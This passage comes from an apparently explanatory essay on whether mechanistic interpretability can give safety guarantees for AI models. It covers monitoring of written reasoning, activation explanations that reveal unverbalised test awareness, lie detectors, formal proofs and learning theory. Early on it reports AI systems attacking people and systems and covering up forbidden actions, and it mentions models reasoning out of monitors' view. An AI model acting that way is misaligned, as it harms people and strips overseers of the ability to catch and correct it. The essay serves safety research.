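One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor models, which is to read the reasoning models write out before they answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will have to look at activations.

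Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what led it to act. Partial explanations are best at answering questions like these, which are about one known event.

Monitoring is harder because developers have to recognise a harmful mechanism when it becomes active, even though they don't have to find every one in advance. If they had never examined the unit with 20 conditions, they could record its activation changing from 0 to 1 without realising that the change mattered.

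A tool from May 2026 may help with unfamiliar mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in English and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. If a description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be poor. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. They confirmed these findings with other methods.

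They needed that confirmation because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that the describing model can invent thoughts that the original never had, and that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it. The post also complains more broadly that if researchers judge interpretability only by its scores on practical tasks, the methods that score well will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

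### Should anyone still aim for full understanding?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a check-up like an MRI scan that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including deception and power-seeking. Testing from the outside can't replace this, because a deceptive model may lie. Amodei also hoped that developers who could see inside a model might block every "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. At present, they can find a jailbreak only by trying it.

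Amodei expected such scans within five to ten years and said Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". This would be very valuable, but detecting most problems is much less than a guarantee. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the team had found at most 3% of the concepts. Even that percentage is doubtful, because the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary researchers use.

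In a comment on the DeepMind team's announcement, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the team chose its projects. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that scientists who ask which work will be useful within ten years tend to steer away from such discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

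The warning is fair, but Newton and Darwin were chosen as examples because they succeeded. Plenty of other curious people spent their lives on theories that led nowhere, and nobody could have known in advance who would succeed. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should do undirected work, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. Neither side has much evidence about the right balance. The DeepMind team likes to explore an idea for roughly two weeks before checking whether it is useful. But a guarantee about a whole model, if one is possible, seems unlikely to come from a series of two-week projects.

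Some newer arguments propose using AI to explain networks. Cammarata, who is optimistic about understanding individual neurons, proposes having large numbers of AI agents test explanations with experiments, which he calls working "at agentic scale". The blogger tsogt adds in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretability* (2026) that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. If so, developers could use a model they already trust to examine a stronger one they don't trust.

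Automation would help most with the labour. A person can't read 3 million words about the neurons active for a single word of text, but a group of agents can. Automation wouldn't solve the problem of identifiability, since agents can also find thousands of explanations that fit the same results. And if only AI systems can follow the finished account, people will have to trust an explanation they can't follow themselves. The guarantee would be only as reliable as the systems that produced it, unless people had an independent way to check their work.

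### Is the whole approach mistaken?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that more labour would help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and are hard to explain from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following individual molecules. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that anyone could compress an enormous model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They point to years of disappointing results and recommend working from the top down. Researchers would start with a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of activity across the network that accompanies it, and learn to monitor or control that pattern.

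A mechanist can accept much of this, because a mechanism's parts don't have to be small. Weather forecasters' computers, for example, divide the atmosphere into boxes many kilometres across and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The boxes are parts, and what happens between them explains the rain. Patterns spread across a network can also be parts. The vector for awareness of tests is one, and researchers showed that it mattered by intervening on it.

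This reply defends mechanistic explanation, but it doesn't show that such explanation can provide guarantees. Forecasters understand storms very well and still can't promise that there won't be one next month. The top-down approach doesn't offer a guarantee either. If researchers find a pattern for dishonesty by studying known lies, the pattern may miss lies of a different kind. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a test and still fail on a model with a subtler strategy.

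### Turning mechanisms into proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input without anyone testing each one, and a computer can check the proof no matter who or what wrote it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to build such proofs from a network's mechanisms. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then proved a minimum accuracy for each one.

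Suppose the list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) lists and count the mistakes. This gives an exact result, but it is impossible for a language model, which has too many possible inputs to test.

Researchers can write a shorter proof by using the mechanism. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. If the weights guarantee that a larger number always gets much more attention than a smaller one, researchers only need to compare numbers in pairs, and there are only 64², or 4,096, ordered pairs. They then have to show that copying the largest number raises its score by more than the rest of the network could lower it.

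Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. A proof is therefore an unusually strict test of an explanation, because any part of the network that the explanation ignores weakens the guarantee.

But shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. Imagine that the right answer leads by 5 points and that ten small, unexplained effects each add or subtract up to 1 point. In practice they mostly cancel out, and the network gets the answer right. A proof that doesn't examine how they combine has to allow for all ten subtracting a full point at once, which would more than erase the lead, so it can't guarantee the answer. Examining the combinations would help, but even if each effect had only two possible values, ten effects would have 1,024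 combinations and 100 would have about 10³⁰. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. A language model would have far more unexplained effects, many in the long tail of messy rules that researchers would like to ignore.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "Outputs the largest number" is exact, but nobody has an equally exact definition of deception. And a proof that a model is at least 99.9% accurate would not establish what the model does in the other 0.1% of cases.

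### Laws for whole networks

A general theory might support claims about whole networks without anyone having to examine their parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one is emerging, and call it "learning mechanics". It would describe how training changes a network, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. The signs of progress they cite include simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and patterns that recur in very different networks.

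One of their examples is a law about the size of training steps. In each step, training changes a weight θ by an amount that depends on a chosen step size η and on the slope of the loss:

new θ = θ − η × slope

Suppose the loss for a single weight θ is ½sθ², where s measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is sθ, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, and θ gets closer to its best value of 0 with every step. If s is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and θ gets further away. The boundary is s = 2/η, which here is 20.

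Networks with millions of weights often stay close to this boundary. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when every training step uses all of the data, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. The law describes the whole network, and applying it doesn't require dividing the network into features or circuits.

Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to describe everything. They say a theory that did would be of little use, like a map as big as the world. They see mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. They hope their theory will give safety research firmer foundations.

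So far the theory mostly concerns averages, and its supporters prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to strict limits on the worst case. This is a serious limitation for safety. The harmful unit with 20 conditions is active for fewer than one in a million combinations, so a theory could predict the model's average behaviour to within 0.01% and miss the unit entirely. A theory of training could still help if it could predict how often a pattern must appear in the training data before a network learns to respond to it. Developers could then search the data for dangerous patterns that appear at least that often, which may be easier than searching the network.
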